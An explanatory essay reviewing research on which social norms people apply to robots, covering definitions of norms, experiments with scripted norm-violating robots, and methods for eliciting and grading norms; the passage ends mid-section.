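# Which Social Norms People Apply to Robots, and How Norm Inventories for Machines Are Built

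## What a norm is, and what it means for one to apply to a robot

Social norms are informal rules of conduct that members of a group follow and demand of one another. They range from small matters, such as queueing for coffee or lowering one's voice in a library, to weightier ones, such as keeping promises. As robots start working in hospitals, schools and homes, psychologists and roboticists have begun to study which of these rules people extend to machines. The question applies most directly to social robots, which are designed to interact with people through means such as speech, gesture and gaze.

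*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a nurse-assistant robot that a supervising nurse sends to deliver medication to a patient. A human assistant would know without thinking to keep quiet in the patient's room, but to speak up when bringing medication and to answer if the patient asks something. The rules change again if a doctor or visitor is in the room. The patient and staff might waive some of these rules for the robot. They might also add a few that no human assistant has to follow, such as a rule that the robot must make clear whether its camera is running.

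Harder cases come up on the same ward. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, asked in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the doctor who could approve it is unavailable. To find out what people would demand of the robot in either case, researchers first need a measurable definition of a norm.

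### The five parts of a norm

For Malle and colleagues, a norm is an instruction to do something, or to refrain from it, that holds in a particular community and context. Two conditions turn an instruction into a norm. A sufficient number of people must actually follow it, and they must demand of each other, to some degree, that everyone does. "Sufficient" will usually mean a majority, according to Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, though the threshold may vary with the norm and the community. In symbols:

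N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S stands for the community. Strangers may greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or pressing their palms together, and each greeting is correct in some communities and odd in others. Norms also differ between groups as small as households. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI models that control a household robot, reverses the household's rules in 11 episodes to test whether models that had passed under the familiar rules were attending to those rules or relying on prior knowledge of custom. A robot that knows only what most households do will make mistakes in a household that does the opposite. Malle wrote in the Robohub essay that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as people would say of a newborn child.

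C is the context. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) lists the place, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. The context also includes what is at stake, as the morphine case shows. A boxer may hit a near stranger in the ring but not in the car park. People rarely spell such things out, and some tests for robots now reflect this. In *NormAct* (2026), the model receives an ordinary errand and a picture of the scene, but isn't told the norm that bears on the errand, such as staying out of private rooms or walking up to a person before talking to them.

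A is the action, which can be as specific as holding out one's hand after the other person has done so or as abstract as showing respect. Omissions also count as actions.

D is the deontic operator, a term from the logic of duty and permission. It marks the action as prescribed (one must), prohibited (one must not) or permitted (one may). The subscript f gives the norm's force, which is how strongly people demand the action or its avoidance. English words for force range from "suggested" to "required" for prescriptions and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues suggest that a single scale could represent all of these, with −1 for the strongest prohibition, 0 for permission and +1 for the strongest prescription. Only the people on the ward can settle whether announcing oneself at Ms. Jones's door belongs near +1 or closer to 0.

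P is prevalence, the share of the community that follows the norm. Force and prevalence tend to rise together, but neither is a reliable measure of the other. Malle and colleagues observe in the 2019 paper that demand for a norm sometimes stays strong after compliance has begun to fall. People may also follow a weakly demanded norm almost without exception because doing so benefits them.

A prescription specifies what the robot should do at the door, whereas a prohibition rules out one action and leaves all others open. The list of things one must not do in a patient's room is endless. Prohibitions are also hard to learn by watching, because people who follow them do nothing an observer could see. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, mentions the rule against staring at passers-by, which foreigners can only learn by trial and error. Permissions leave the choice open, so that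 one may, for example, sit or stand in a waiting room without anyone minding.

Other definitions have fewer conditions. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI models understand norms, defines "physical social norms" as shared expectations about how actors behave and interact in an environment they share. In one of its examples, a robot does not use a dangerous cutting tool while people are present, whereas a cruder machine would stop only when touched. The definition does not include how strong or widespread a norm is, so it cannot distinguish a rule everyone insists on from a courtesy.

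Arnold and Scheutz (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Extended Norms*. The principles that bear on a situation may be incompletely specified, and may be discoverable only through what the agent does and how people interact with it. If they are right, a norm with all five slots filled in describes only one moment in an ongoing negotiation. That seems plausible for a role as new as the nurse-assistant robot's. It is a good reason to keep any recorded norm open to correction, but a weaker reason to stop recording norms.

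### Norms as expectations

Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, defines social norms in terms of what individuals prefer and what they believe about one another. In her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people in it know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people expect them to follow it, though for some individuals this matters only if those others might also reward or punish them. For example, someone cutting a cake may be tempted to take a larger slice, particularly if nobody is looking. She cuts equal pieces because she believes that others do so and that they think she should, and she would no longer want to if she lost either belief.

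Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests conflict but everyone could still gain from cooperating. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Both therefore defect and get their third-best outcome, when mutual cooperation would have given them their second-best. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, shows how a norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator now brings sanctions and drops to third place, while mutual cooperation moves up to first. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Conventions, such as driving on the right, need no such change, because nobody gains by driving on the left alone.

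Bicchieri's two expectations correspond closely to the two conditions in Malle's definition, that people follow an instruction and that they demand others follow it. The accounts differ on norms that nobody is seen to follow. Malle requires that people actually follow the instruction, whereas Bicchieri requires only that many would follow it if their expectations were met. She cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them under an obligation. Returned favours would have been rare, yet a norm of reciprocity explained why the Ik worked at night.

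When robots are new to a role, there is no established conduct to count. If people already apply the rule to human assistants, researchers can at least measure how many human assistants follow it. If people would apply the rule only to machines, P has no value yet, and researchers can measure only the demand. By Malle's definition, some of what people report about robots is therefore a set of candidate norms, because the demand exists but the practice does not yet.

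### Preferences, habits and values

Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, because people do it and demand it of each other. Many people also put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand that of each other, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. A robot that learned only by watching a café would see both behaviours often, so it couldn't distinguish the norm from the preference by frequency alone. The submitted draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives a similar example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. The line is orderly and uniform, while people eat their ice cream in different ways, and this difference is a clue that lining up is the norm. Better evidence comes from what follows the behaviour, such as how others react when somebody pushes in.

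A habit can be as widespread as a norm, but it doesn't depend on expecting other people to comply. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth in the morning, which she would do whether or not she expected others to. Values such as loyalty or honesty are ideals that a person can live up to through many actions in many situations, whereas a norm specifies the action and the context. For example, waiting for an answer before opening a patient's door is a norm that serves the value of respect for her privacy.

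Law and morality are harder to separate from social norms. Legal rules are explicit, and the state backs them with formal sanctions. On Bicchieri's account, moral rules bind people regardless of what others do. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but can't excuse killing prisoners by saying that others do it. She allows that the line between social and moral norms is debatable, and Malle's group treats the two together. That is probably sensible for a hospital robot, since the staff will want it to be both polite and harmless and are unlikely to sort their demands into social and moral ones.

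### Norms that people believe in by mistake

People can be wrong about what their community demands. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil use the term "illusory norm" for an instruction that a person takes to be a norm even though community members neither follow it nor expect others to. The belief still guides the person's behaviour, so a psychologist trying to predict that behaviour can treat the norm as real for that person.

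The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites research in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their own view is unusual although most others share it. A norm can persist because of such errors. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but see every other woman wearing one. Each may conclude that the others wear it out of conviction and expect her to do the same. All of them therefore comply, and nobody finds out how few support the rule. The women are mistaken only about what others think, since the behaviour itself is widespread.

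Anyone who collects norms by asking people faces this problem, because the wording of the question determines which belief they report. People asked "What should the assistant do here?" give their own opinion, while people asked "What do people here think the assistant should do?" say what they believe others think, which is often the better guide to how people behave. The landlords would have answered the two questions differently, and a robot that followed their guesses about one another would turn away couples whom every one of them was willing to accept.

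### Three things that "applies to a robot" can mean

Applying a norm to a robot is something people do, and they can do it whether or not the robot complies. For Malle and colleagues, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the action, and tries to perform it for that reason. A robot that stays silent in Ms. Jones's room because its loudspeaker has failed is therefore not complying with the rule of quiet, though the nurses may still hold it to that rule.

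Holding a robot to a rule can mean expecting it to act in a certain way. Before the nurse-assistant robot has done anything, people think it should announce itself. A designer deciding what the robot will do at the door needs to know about such expectations. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines how far people are likely to apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems, including robots, that take on human social roles. A robot's body may also affect what people expect of it. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports a survey about a self-driving cart among pedestrians. The reason for the survey was that people might expect different behavior from a vehicle of that size and speed than from a small robot in the same place.

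Designers can also influence expectations by giving a robot humanlike looks, speech, movement or apparent feelings, which is called anthropomorphic design. A face and a voice may lead people to treat the machine as they would a person in the same job. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* focuses on conduct, arguing that social robots should behave similarly to humans and that they can do so only if they coordinate their behaviour with people's social expectations.

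People may also use a norm to judge a robot after the fact. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe moral norms as the standards by which people assess morally relevant behaviour. Blame for breaking a rule is therefore some evidence that the rule was in force. The evidence is indirect because blame depends on other things too, and people may expect a robot to follow a rule without blaming it for breaking the rule. Ms. Jones's family might expect the robot to withhold extra morphine and still not blame it for giving in, if they think that a machine cannot be at fault or that the fault lies with the hospital. They might also blame the manufacturer. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that most AI systems stand between a user and the company that made them.

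Finally, people may think that humans owe the robot certain treatment, for example that visitors should not kick it or shout at it. Such a norm governs what visitors do, so it doesn't settle how the robot should behave. Everyone on a ward could agree that nobody may kick the nurse-assistant robot and still not know whether it should knock before entering a room. Ethicists take the treatment of robots seriously. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), an essay on social robots and informed consent, cites work on extending legal protection to such robots and on violent behaviour towards them.

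## What research on robots and norms measured, and what it left out

In most of the dozens of experiments on robots and social norms, researchers decided in advance what the norm was and then measured how people reacted when a robot followed or broke it. These experiments can show that whether a robot follows a norm affects how people feel about it, but they are much less useful for finding out which norms people would name if asked about a robot on a hospital ward.

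### What 69 studies covered

*The Role of Social Norms in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lawrence, Jouaiti and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of this research. An earlier version, with a full breakdown of the studies, is a chapter of Lawrence's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*. The reviewers searched five databases up to February 2023 and found 3,227 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they had 204 articles to read in full. They dropped 118 of these, more than half, because they contained no user study. The final set had 69 articles, including five that experts in the field had suggested. Some of the 69 put people in a room with a robot, while others used simulations, videos or still pictures.

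The reviewers sorted the studies by the type of norm and by whether they were mainly about a robot conforming to norms or violating them. Some articles count more than once.

| Type of norm | Conformity | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4 | 14 |
| Navigation | 7 | 11 |
| Proxemics (distance and approach) | 5 | 9 |
| Social conduct | – | 6 |
| Group | 4 | – |
| Cultural | 4 | – |
| Behavioural | – | 4 |
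| Performance | – | 3 |
| Perception | – | 3 |
| Cheating | – | 2 |
| Cognitive | – | 1 |
| Ethics | – | 1 |

Communication, navigation and proxemics account for 50 of the 78 entries, so researchers know a fair amount about how a robot should pass someone in a corridor. They know much less about general conduct, such as queueing or not littering, which only six studies examined.

People usually rated robots as more acceptable and trustworthy when they followed social norms, such as keeping to the right or asking permission to pass through a blocked path. But in two navigation studies, following social norms did not always make the robot seem more socially intelligent. In another study, people found a robot less intrusive when it waited for a lift in a fixed spot outside the queue, which is not how a polite person would behave. This may be a norm that applies only to machines, and the researchers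 could find it only because they had thought to test that position.

The review also shows how hard it is to classify a robot's behaviour when nobody has established the norm. In one of the 69 studies, a robot tried to get the user to start the interaction, and people found it natural and friendly. Lawrence cites this study in the results as an example of adhering to social norms, but in the discussion as an example of a robot that broke a norm and was liked for it. Either reading could be right, depending on what people expect of a robot in that situation.

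### Robots that cheat, curse and steal

In a violation experiment, some participants meet a robot that breaks a rule and others meet one that doesn't. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) assigned 80 people around Yale University to four conditions of 20 and had each person play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. The robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. In the cheating condition, it changed its hand gesture and announced that it had won. In the other conditions, it swore, told the participant they were bad at the game, or said it needed to stretch its hand. The stretch was the control because it is a social behaviour that breaks no norm.

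All three violations drew more emotional expressions than the stretch did. Cheating also prompted more talk, with participants in that condition speaking an average of 35% of all their words during the rounds in which the robot cheated, compared with 7% during the equivalent rounds in the control condition. Earlier studies had found that people see a cheating robot as an agent, meaning something that acts on its own intentions, and the researchers wanted to know whether any broken norm would have the same effect. In a questionnaire afterwards, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent.

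The experiment is weaker as evidence about norms. Yasuda and colleagues chose cursing because it breaks norms in many human contexts, and insults because, like cheating, they are aimed at the participant. They did not first ask whether people think it is acceptable for a robot to swear. They also counted any non-neutral expression as a sign that the participant had detected a violation. Many people in the cursing and insulting conditions looked amused, but a coder watching the video can't tell whether they were reacting to a breach of manners or just to hearing a robot swear.

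The Waterloo experiment in Lawrence's thesis came closer to measuring a norm, because it asked participants how serious each violation was. Sixty-two people took part, and the analysis used 60, half of them in a control group. Each participant played a scavenger hunt against a wheeled robot with one arm, and believed that every object they found would earn them two dollars. In the violation group, the robot:

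- rammed boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object behind them
- kept searching into the participant's turn
- made a loud noise in a laboratory where participants had been asked to keep quiet
- took a cup from the participant's bin and counted it as its own

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, the severity of breaches of four norms that the researchers had picked in advance. All four averages were above the midpoint of 4, but only the ratings for the noise and the theft were significantly above it. Everyone noticed the robot ramming the boxes, so inattention can't explain why the rating for that act wasn't. The experimenters had supplied the noise rule by telling participants that colleagues nearby were doing noise-sensitive work, so the noise rating needs some care.

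The violation group trusted the robot less than the control group did (12.6 versus 14.7 on a scale from 5 to 25), enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort. Losing may explain some of this, because the theft often gave the robot a narrow win, whereas people in the control group usually beat it. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the experiment, reports that violations made the robot seem less competent, but in the thesis that difference was small and not significant (p = 0.18).

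Sensors on the participants' hands recorded skin responses that indicate arousal, though only 25 people produced usable data. In the violation group, these responses were more frequent during all four violations than while the same people sat reading. But a loud noise or a robot crashing into boxes would startle most people whether or not they thought the robot had broken a rule.

Neither experiment had a human opponent who did the same things, so neither can show whether people hold robots and humans to the same rule. In a study that Lawrence describes, Haring and colleagues made that comparison by having both a robot and a person cheat at rock-paper-scissors. Participants rated the robot as less warm and less competent than the person. Lawrence takes this to suggest that people may apply different norms to the two, but people could also demand fair play equally of both and like the person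 more.

In *Beyond Programming*, McCurry, Harrison and colleagues (2019) showed people videos of robots. They expected viewers to attribute more thoughts and intentions to a robot that broke norms, as people do with human norm-breakers, but viewers did this at least as much for robots that followed norms. According to Lawrence, viewers tended to dismiss the violations, which included littering and cutting in line, as unintentional or implausible. This makes a mild reaction hard to interpret, because viewers who think a littering robot has malfunctioned may still believe that robots shouldn't litter.

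### What acceptance surveys ask

Surveys could avoid some of these problems by asking people directly about norms, but most surveys about robots measure acceptance, meaning whether people would want a robot and what they think of it. The questionnaire that participants filled in before the Waterloo scavenger hunt is typical. Its ten scales included anxiety, trust, usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment. High scores on all the positive scales would not show whether someone thinks a robot should knock before entering a bedroom.

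In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues criticized earlier research on household robots for asking "general questions". That research had examined which tasks people expect a robot to do, how much autonomy people of different ages would allow it, and what makes them accept one. They argued that norms depend on the situation, so a survey needs specific, realistic scenarios.

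Acceptance research uses the word "norm" in a different sense. A "subjective norm" is a person's belief about what the important people in their life want them to do. For example, a woman might believe that her children want her to get a care robot. The term does not cover how the robot should behave once it is in her house.

Even research that claims to be about context can leave it out. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, searched 12 years of robotics publications and found 58 papers in which the term "social context" was prominent. Only four defined it, and two of those defined it by movement alone, as the positions and velocities of the other agents or the angle at which two agents approach each other. Such definitions are adequate for avoiding collisions, but they can't distinguish a library from a bar.

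### Computers as social actors

A separate line of research, called "computers as social actors", starts from people's behaviour towards machines. Its best-known claim is Reeves and Nass's "media equation", which holds that people act towards technology much as they act towards each other. Thompson and colleagues point out that this does not always hold for robots, which differ from other computers in having a body. If it did, human norms would be enough, and nobody would need to collect separate ones for robots.

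Even when people respond socially to a robot, their responses are poor evidence of the norms they think it should follow. One experiment in the Waterloo review found that people returned favours to a robot, and did so more when the robot itself followed a reciprocal strategy. This shows that a human norm guided how people treated the robot, but not whether they thought the robot ought to return favours.

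*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people may behave as though an AI system wants things, such as money, while explicitly denying that it does. This mismatch is a problem for surveys as well as experiments, because someone who says that a robot needn't say thank you might still be annoyed when it doesn't. A survey can establish what people say they demand, but researchers still have to check those answers against how people react to an actual robot.

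### Asking the researchers

*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023), published in *Interaction Studies*, observes that earlier experiments had tested norm-following only in specific scenarios. It therefore reports a survey that asked researchers in relevant fields how they think norm-following affects the perception of robots independently of any scenario, and what would make a good benchmark for it. This approach may help in designing experiments, but it is poorly suited to finding norms, because a norm without a scenario lacks the context that determines when it applies.

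The project also included an interactive session on whether robots should follow human social norms or have their own, which specialists evidently still regarded as an open question. Specialists can't determine what patients or library users would expect by discussing it among themselves, and their professional norms may influence their views. Tanqueray and Larsson (2023), in *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, studied those professional norms through interviews with experts and an ethnography of a 2021 conference on human-robot interaction. They found that the development of social robots relied heavily on this research community and lacked clear legal involvement.

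### How researchers described the gap

Several groups have pointed out that the basic data were missing. In 2019, Li and colleagues knew of no earlier survey that had asked people which norms robots should follow in specific situations and how robots should rank those norms when they conflict. Some expectations had been recorded, since Lawrence cites work by Walters and colleagues in which people expected robots not to block their way or interrupt conversations. Researchers still lacked a survey that covered many situations and asked what the robot should do in each. Li and colleagues then ran one with participants in China and the United States, although they wrote the possible actions themselves and participants only rated them.

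Malle and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020, in the paper that introduced the nurse-assistant robot. They found that little work had gone into identifying the norms relevant to a robot's role. Computer scientists do have methods for what they call norm identification, and *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of them. However, those studies deal with systems of interacting artificial agents, and the review lists real-world applicability among the gaps.

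In 2025, Reinecke and colleagues called for a research programme on the norms between humans and AI systems. They write that whether people apply the norms of human relationships to AI is "first and foremost an empirical question", and they give two reasons to expect differences. A norm of care requires friends to attend to each other's needs, but the researchers assume that an AI system has no needs. Norms of fair exchange are also hard to apply when one party can't benefit and has a company behind it.

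The programme would extend a method that researchers have used on human relationships. In that work, Americans judged how far each kind of relationship should involve care, exchange, hierarchy and sex. They thought, for example, that siblings owe each other a lot of care and should keep little account of favours. These profiles predicted how other people would judge particular acts, such as refusing a boss's reasonable order. Reinecke and colleagues propose collecting the same kind of judgements about AI systems in roles such as colleague, assistant, teacher and friend, and testing whether they predict people's moral judgements of what those systems do.

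They also argue that regulators need this information. Laws and guidelines on AI require respect for privacy, but respecting someone's privacy involves different things for a friend than for an employer, and the same may be true of an AI therapist and an AI work assistant.

The proposal is mainly about chatbots, and it deals with whole relationships. Knowing that people expect an assistant to defer to its supervisor would help the designer of a ward robot only a little, because the designer has to decide what the robot does in specific situations, such as at a particular door. To learn what people expect there, researchers would have to let the public name the norms, because a list drawn up by researchers can omit rules they never thought of, such as the one about the nurse-assistant robot's camera. The questions would have to specify the place and the robot's role, and other people would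 then need to rate how strongly they demand each action. Researchers would also have to ask the same questions about a human in the same job. If people say that a robot must keep its voice down on the ward at night, only their answers about a human nurse can show whether they are extending an ordinary rule to the robot or holding it to a stricter one.

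## Finding the norms of a place and a role

To learn the norms of a place, researchers can show people the place and ask what one should do there. This is a form of norm elicitation, which means finding out from people which norms they hold for a context. Malle's group developed two paired elicitation tasks. In norm generation, people write down the norms that come to mind. In norm detection, other people decide which actions on a list are norms for that place. Neither task measures how strongly people demand an action, so Malle also tested which English words mark weak and strong norms.

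### Norm generation

For the generation study in their 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw four pictures from a set of eight, which showed a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a jogging path, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. They had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as they could think of. Some people typed what one is "supposed to do here" (prescriptions), and the rest typed what one is "not allowed to do here" (prohibitions).

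*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account, with 119 participants, some of whom listed what one is "allowed" to do. Before each picture, participants read a sentence giving their role in it, such as a farm worker at the vegetable harvest. A waiter and a customer in the same restaurant have different things to do, so a picture without a role would have mixed two sets of norms. The researchers picked the scenes from 40 everyday settings and left out private ones, because strangers are more likely to share norms for public places. The results therefore do not cover homes, where many robots are meant to work.

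People word the same norm in different ways, so two coders gave "read", "read a book" and "read books" a single label. They kept "serve customers" and "deliver food" apart, since these could be different norms. The coders agreed more than 80% of the time. The researchers then ranked the norms for each scene by how many people had named them.

Participants produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. They agreed well on the first few norms for each scene and much less on the rest. In the 2021 paper, each prescription in a scene's top ten came from an average of 37% of the people asked for prescriptions, while each top-ten prohibition came from an average of only 27% of those asked for prohibitions. Because the participants were divided by question and by set of pictures, only about 20 people listed each type of norm for each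 scene, so 27% is five or six people. The norms near the bottom of a top-ten list could easily change with a new sample.

The wording of the question also shapes the list. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports what people wrote when asked what is allowed in the library. Reading was the most common answer, given by 84%. Being quiet was mentioned by 32%, the same share as using computers, and it tended to come late in people's answers. Quiet is probably the best-known rule of a library, but it is an odd answer to a question about what is allowed. Anyone who compiled library norms from this question alone would badly underrate it.

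Malle and colleagues ran a second study, with 120 people per type of norm and 30 seconds per scene, to check whether people in such a task just type whatever they associate with the picture. They also asked some participants what they would want to do in the scene, and others simply what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions was also among the ten most common associations. What people wanted to do overlapped more with the norms but still clearly differed from them. The study also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", in case the word "not" had slowed people down, but they still listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

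### How far norms are specific to one scene

To find out whether a designer can reuse the norms for one place in another, Malle and colleagues took the ten most common prescriptions and ten most common prohibitions for each of the eight scenes, which gave 80 entries of each kind. Of the prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene's top ten, compared with 37 (46%) of the prohibitions. In 2021, they reported the same percentage for prescriptions, 48.8% for prohibitions and 82.5% for permissions.

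In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues report a higher figure, with 95% of the norms people mentioned applying to only one context. This early result covers only prescriptions, and they do not give the number of norms it is based on. Part of the difference may come from how the norms were counted. The ten prescriptions in the 2020 analysis that were not unique were five norms that each appeared in two scenes. Counting each of these once leaves 75 different prescriptions, of which 70 (93%) were unique to one scene. Sarathy and colleagues used another cut-off, taking the seven most common permissions per scene, 56 in all, and found only five that appeared in more than one scene.

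The papers use the same eight scenes and seem to draw on overlapping samples, so these figures don't count as four independent confirmations. The best support for the pattern is the second study in the 2021 paper, which collected new data and again found prohibitions to be less specific than prescriptions.

The measure probably exaggerates how specific norms are, because it counts a norm as unique if it misses the top ten everywhere else, even if everyone would accept it in other places when asked. The distinct scenes also seem more likely to have raised apparent specificity than lowered it, since eight restaurants would share many rules that a cave and a boardroom do not. The 2021 paper suggests instead that these scenes may have made specificity look lower than it would among, say, eight places to eat. A hospital robot moves between patient rooms, corridors and a break room, which have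 more in common than the eight pictures did, so more of its norms should carry over from one to the next.

### Norm detection

In the detection task, one group of people judges norms that another group generated. In their first detection study, Malle and colleagues showed 100 participants pictures of four scenes and had them judge 14 actions for each, pressing a key for yes or no. Seven of the actions were "local", among the most common norms for that scene in the generation study, and seven were "nonlocal", taken from the top norms of other scenes. For example, a list of possible permissions for the library combined reading, studying and checking out a book with washing hands (from the restroom), filling boxes (from the harvest) and running (from the jogging path).

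Nearly everyone recognized the local prescriptions, and people rejected the nonlocal ones about half the time. The contrast was weaker for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues repeated the task with 360 participants and all eight scenes. The table gives the share of yes answers in that larger study and the average time people took to say yes, in milliseconds.

| Type of norm | Yes to local actions | Yes to nonlocal actions | Time, local | Time, nonlocal |
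|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

People were about a quarter of a second faster to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene than one that came from elsewhere. Malle and colleagues think the picture immediately brings the scene's prescriptions to mind, so people only have to match the action to something they are already thinking of. By contrast, they think people check whether an action is forbidden only when they consider doing it, because calling every forbidden action to mind in advance would waste effort. Someone arriving at a beach, for example, doesn't need to think about the fact that murder is forbidden there.

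The slow responses to prohibitions fit this account, but it doesn't explain why people were slower with local prohibitions than with nonlocal ones. The researchers say they have no ready explanation. A further study with new scenes, still under way when they wrote, didn't show this reversal, so the reversal may have been due to chance.

The small contrast for prohibitions could also be due to the items, since many prohibitions hold in several scenes. Malle and colleagues tried to rule this out with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, with zero meaning not at all. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. They conclude that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones. But d′ also falls when a nonlocal prohibition is a correct answer, as "no smoking" would be in both a library and a restaurant,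 so the statistic can't fully separate the two explanations.

### Why people agree more when they detect norms

Only about a third of the people who listed permissions for the library mentioned using computers. When Sarathy and colleagues showed people the library's seven local permissions, including using computers, 99% of the answers were yes. Recognizing a norm is easier than recalling one. In the generation task, people have a minute, run out of ideas, and may skip what seems too obvious to type. Coders also lower a norm's count when they treat two similar answers as different norms. The share of people who list a norm is therefore a low estimate of the share who hold it.

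Detection can also err in the other direction, because people can easily say yes to a norm that doesn't apply. Participants accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes. Some of these surely do apply in the new scene, more weakly, but participants may have accepted others because nothing about them seemed wrong. The researchers also excluded 17 people who had said yes to five or fewer of 28 local actions, judging that they had misunderstood the task or weren't cooperating. This is reasonable, but it slightly raises the rates for local norms.

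Generation and detection are therefore most useful in sequence. Researchers can use generation to find norms they might never have thought of, then detection to measure how many people accept them. Detection matters more for prohibitions. If nurses had a minute to list what an assistant must not do on the ward, few would think of reading a patient's chart aloud in the lift, but nearly all would reject it if they saw it on a list. To learn such rules, researchers have to think of the actions first or find them in records of what has gone wrong.

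Both tasks measure how much participants agree on a norm, which the papers sometimes call prevalence, and not how many people follow it. If 95% of people say that one is supposed to wash one's hands in a public restroom, that shows they know the rule. Finding out how many wash their hands would require observing them.

### A vocabulary for the strength of norms

A yes in the detection task doesn't distinguish a courtesy from a strict duty. To do that, researchers need a measure of the norm's strength, or deontic force. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, looked for one in ordinary English. Someone teaching a newcomer the local rules might say that an action is "encouraged", "expected" or "required". If people agree on how to rank such words by strength, researchers can use them as points on a scale.

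In the first of four studies, participants ranked 23 words that Malle had collected from dictionaries and thesauruses, either from "very strongly prescribed" to "not prescribed" or along the same range for prohibitions. In later studies, other people rated words on a numerical scale, and their average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the rankings (r = .98). Malle also gave different groups partly different sets of words to see whether a word's strength depended on its neighbours. The words the sets shared got nearly the same ratings in each.

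The fourth study, with 190 people in the analysis, produced the final scale. Participants imagined that they had joined a new community and that someone was teaching them its norms. They rated each word from 1 to 11 for how strongly the community wants its members to do something or tries to deter them from it. Malle kept words whose average ratings were clearly distinct, which left five for actions the community wants and five for actions it tries to deter.

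| Strength | Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| | encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| | called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| | expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| Strongest | required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

Words for permission fall between the two sides, but not all of them are neutral. People heard "permitted" as slight encouragement and "tolerated" as slight discouragement, with "discretionary" in the middle.

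With this vocabulary, a researcher could ask nurses whether announcing oneself at a patient's door is suggested, expected or required, and get an answer that most English speakers would understand in much the same way. But Malle measured the strength of the words without applying them to particular actions. He points out that "unacceptable" might be stronger when it describes hurting someone than when it describes a lesser offence. He also doesn't know whether the steps between words are equal, for example whether going from "suggested" to "encouraged" adds as much force as going from "encouraged" to "called for". The order of the words is well established, but doing arithmetic with the ratings requires assuming equal steps, which the studies don't show.

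### Rating every behaviour in every situation

Social psychologists asked how much people's sense of proper conduct depends on the situation long before anyone collected norms for robots. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) had 52 undergraduates judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in each of 15 situations, for a total of 225 judgments per student.

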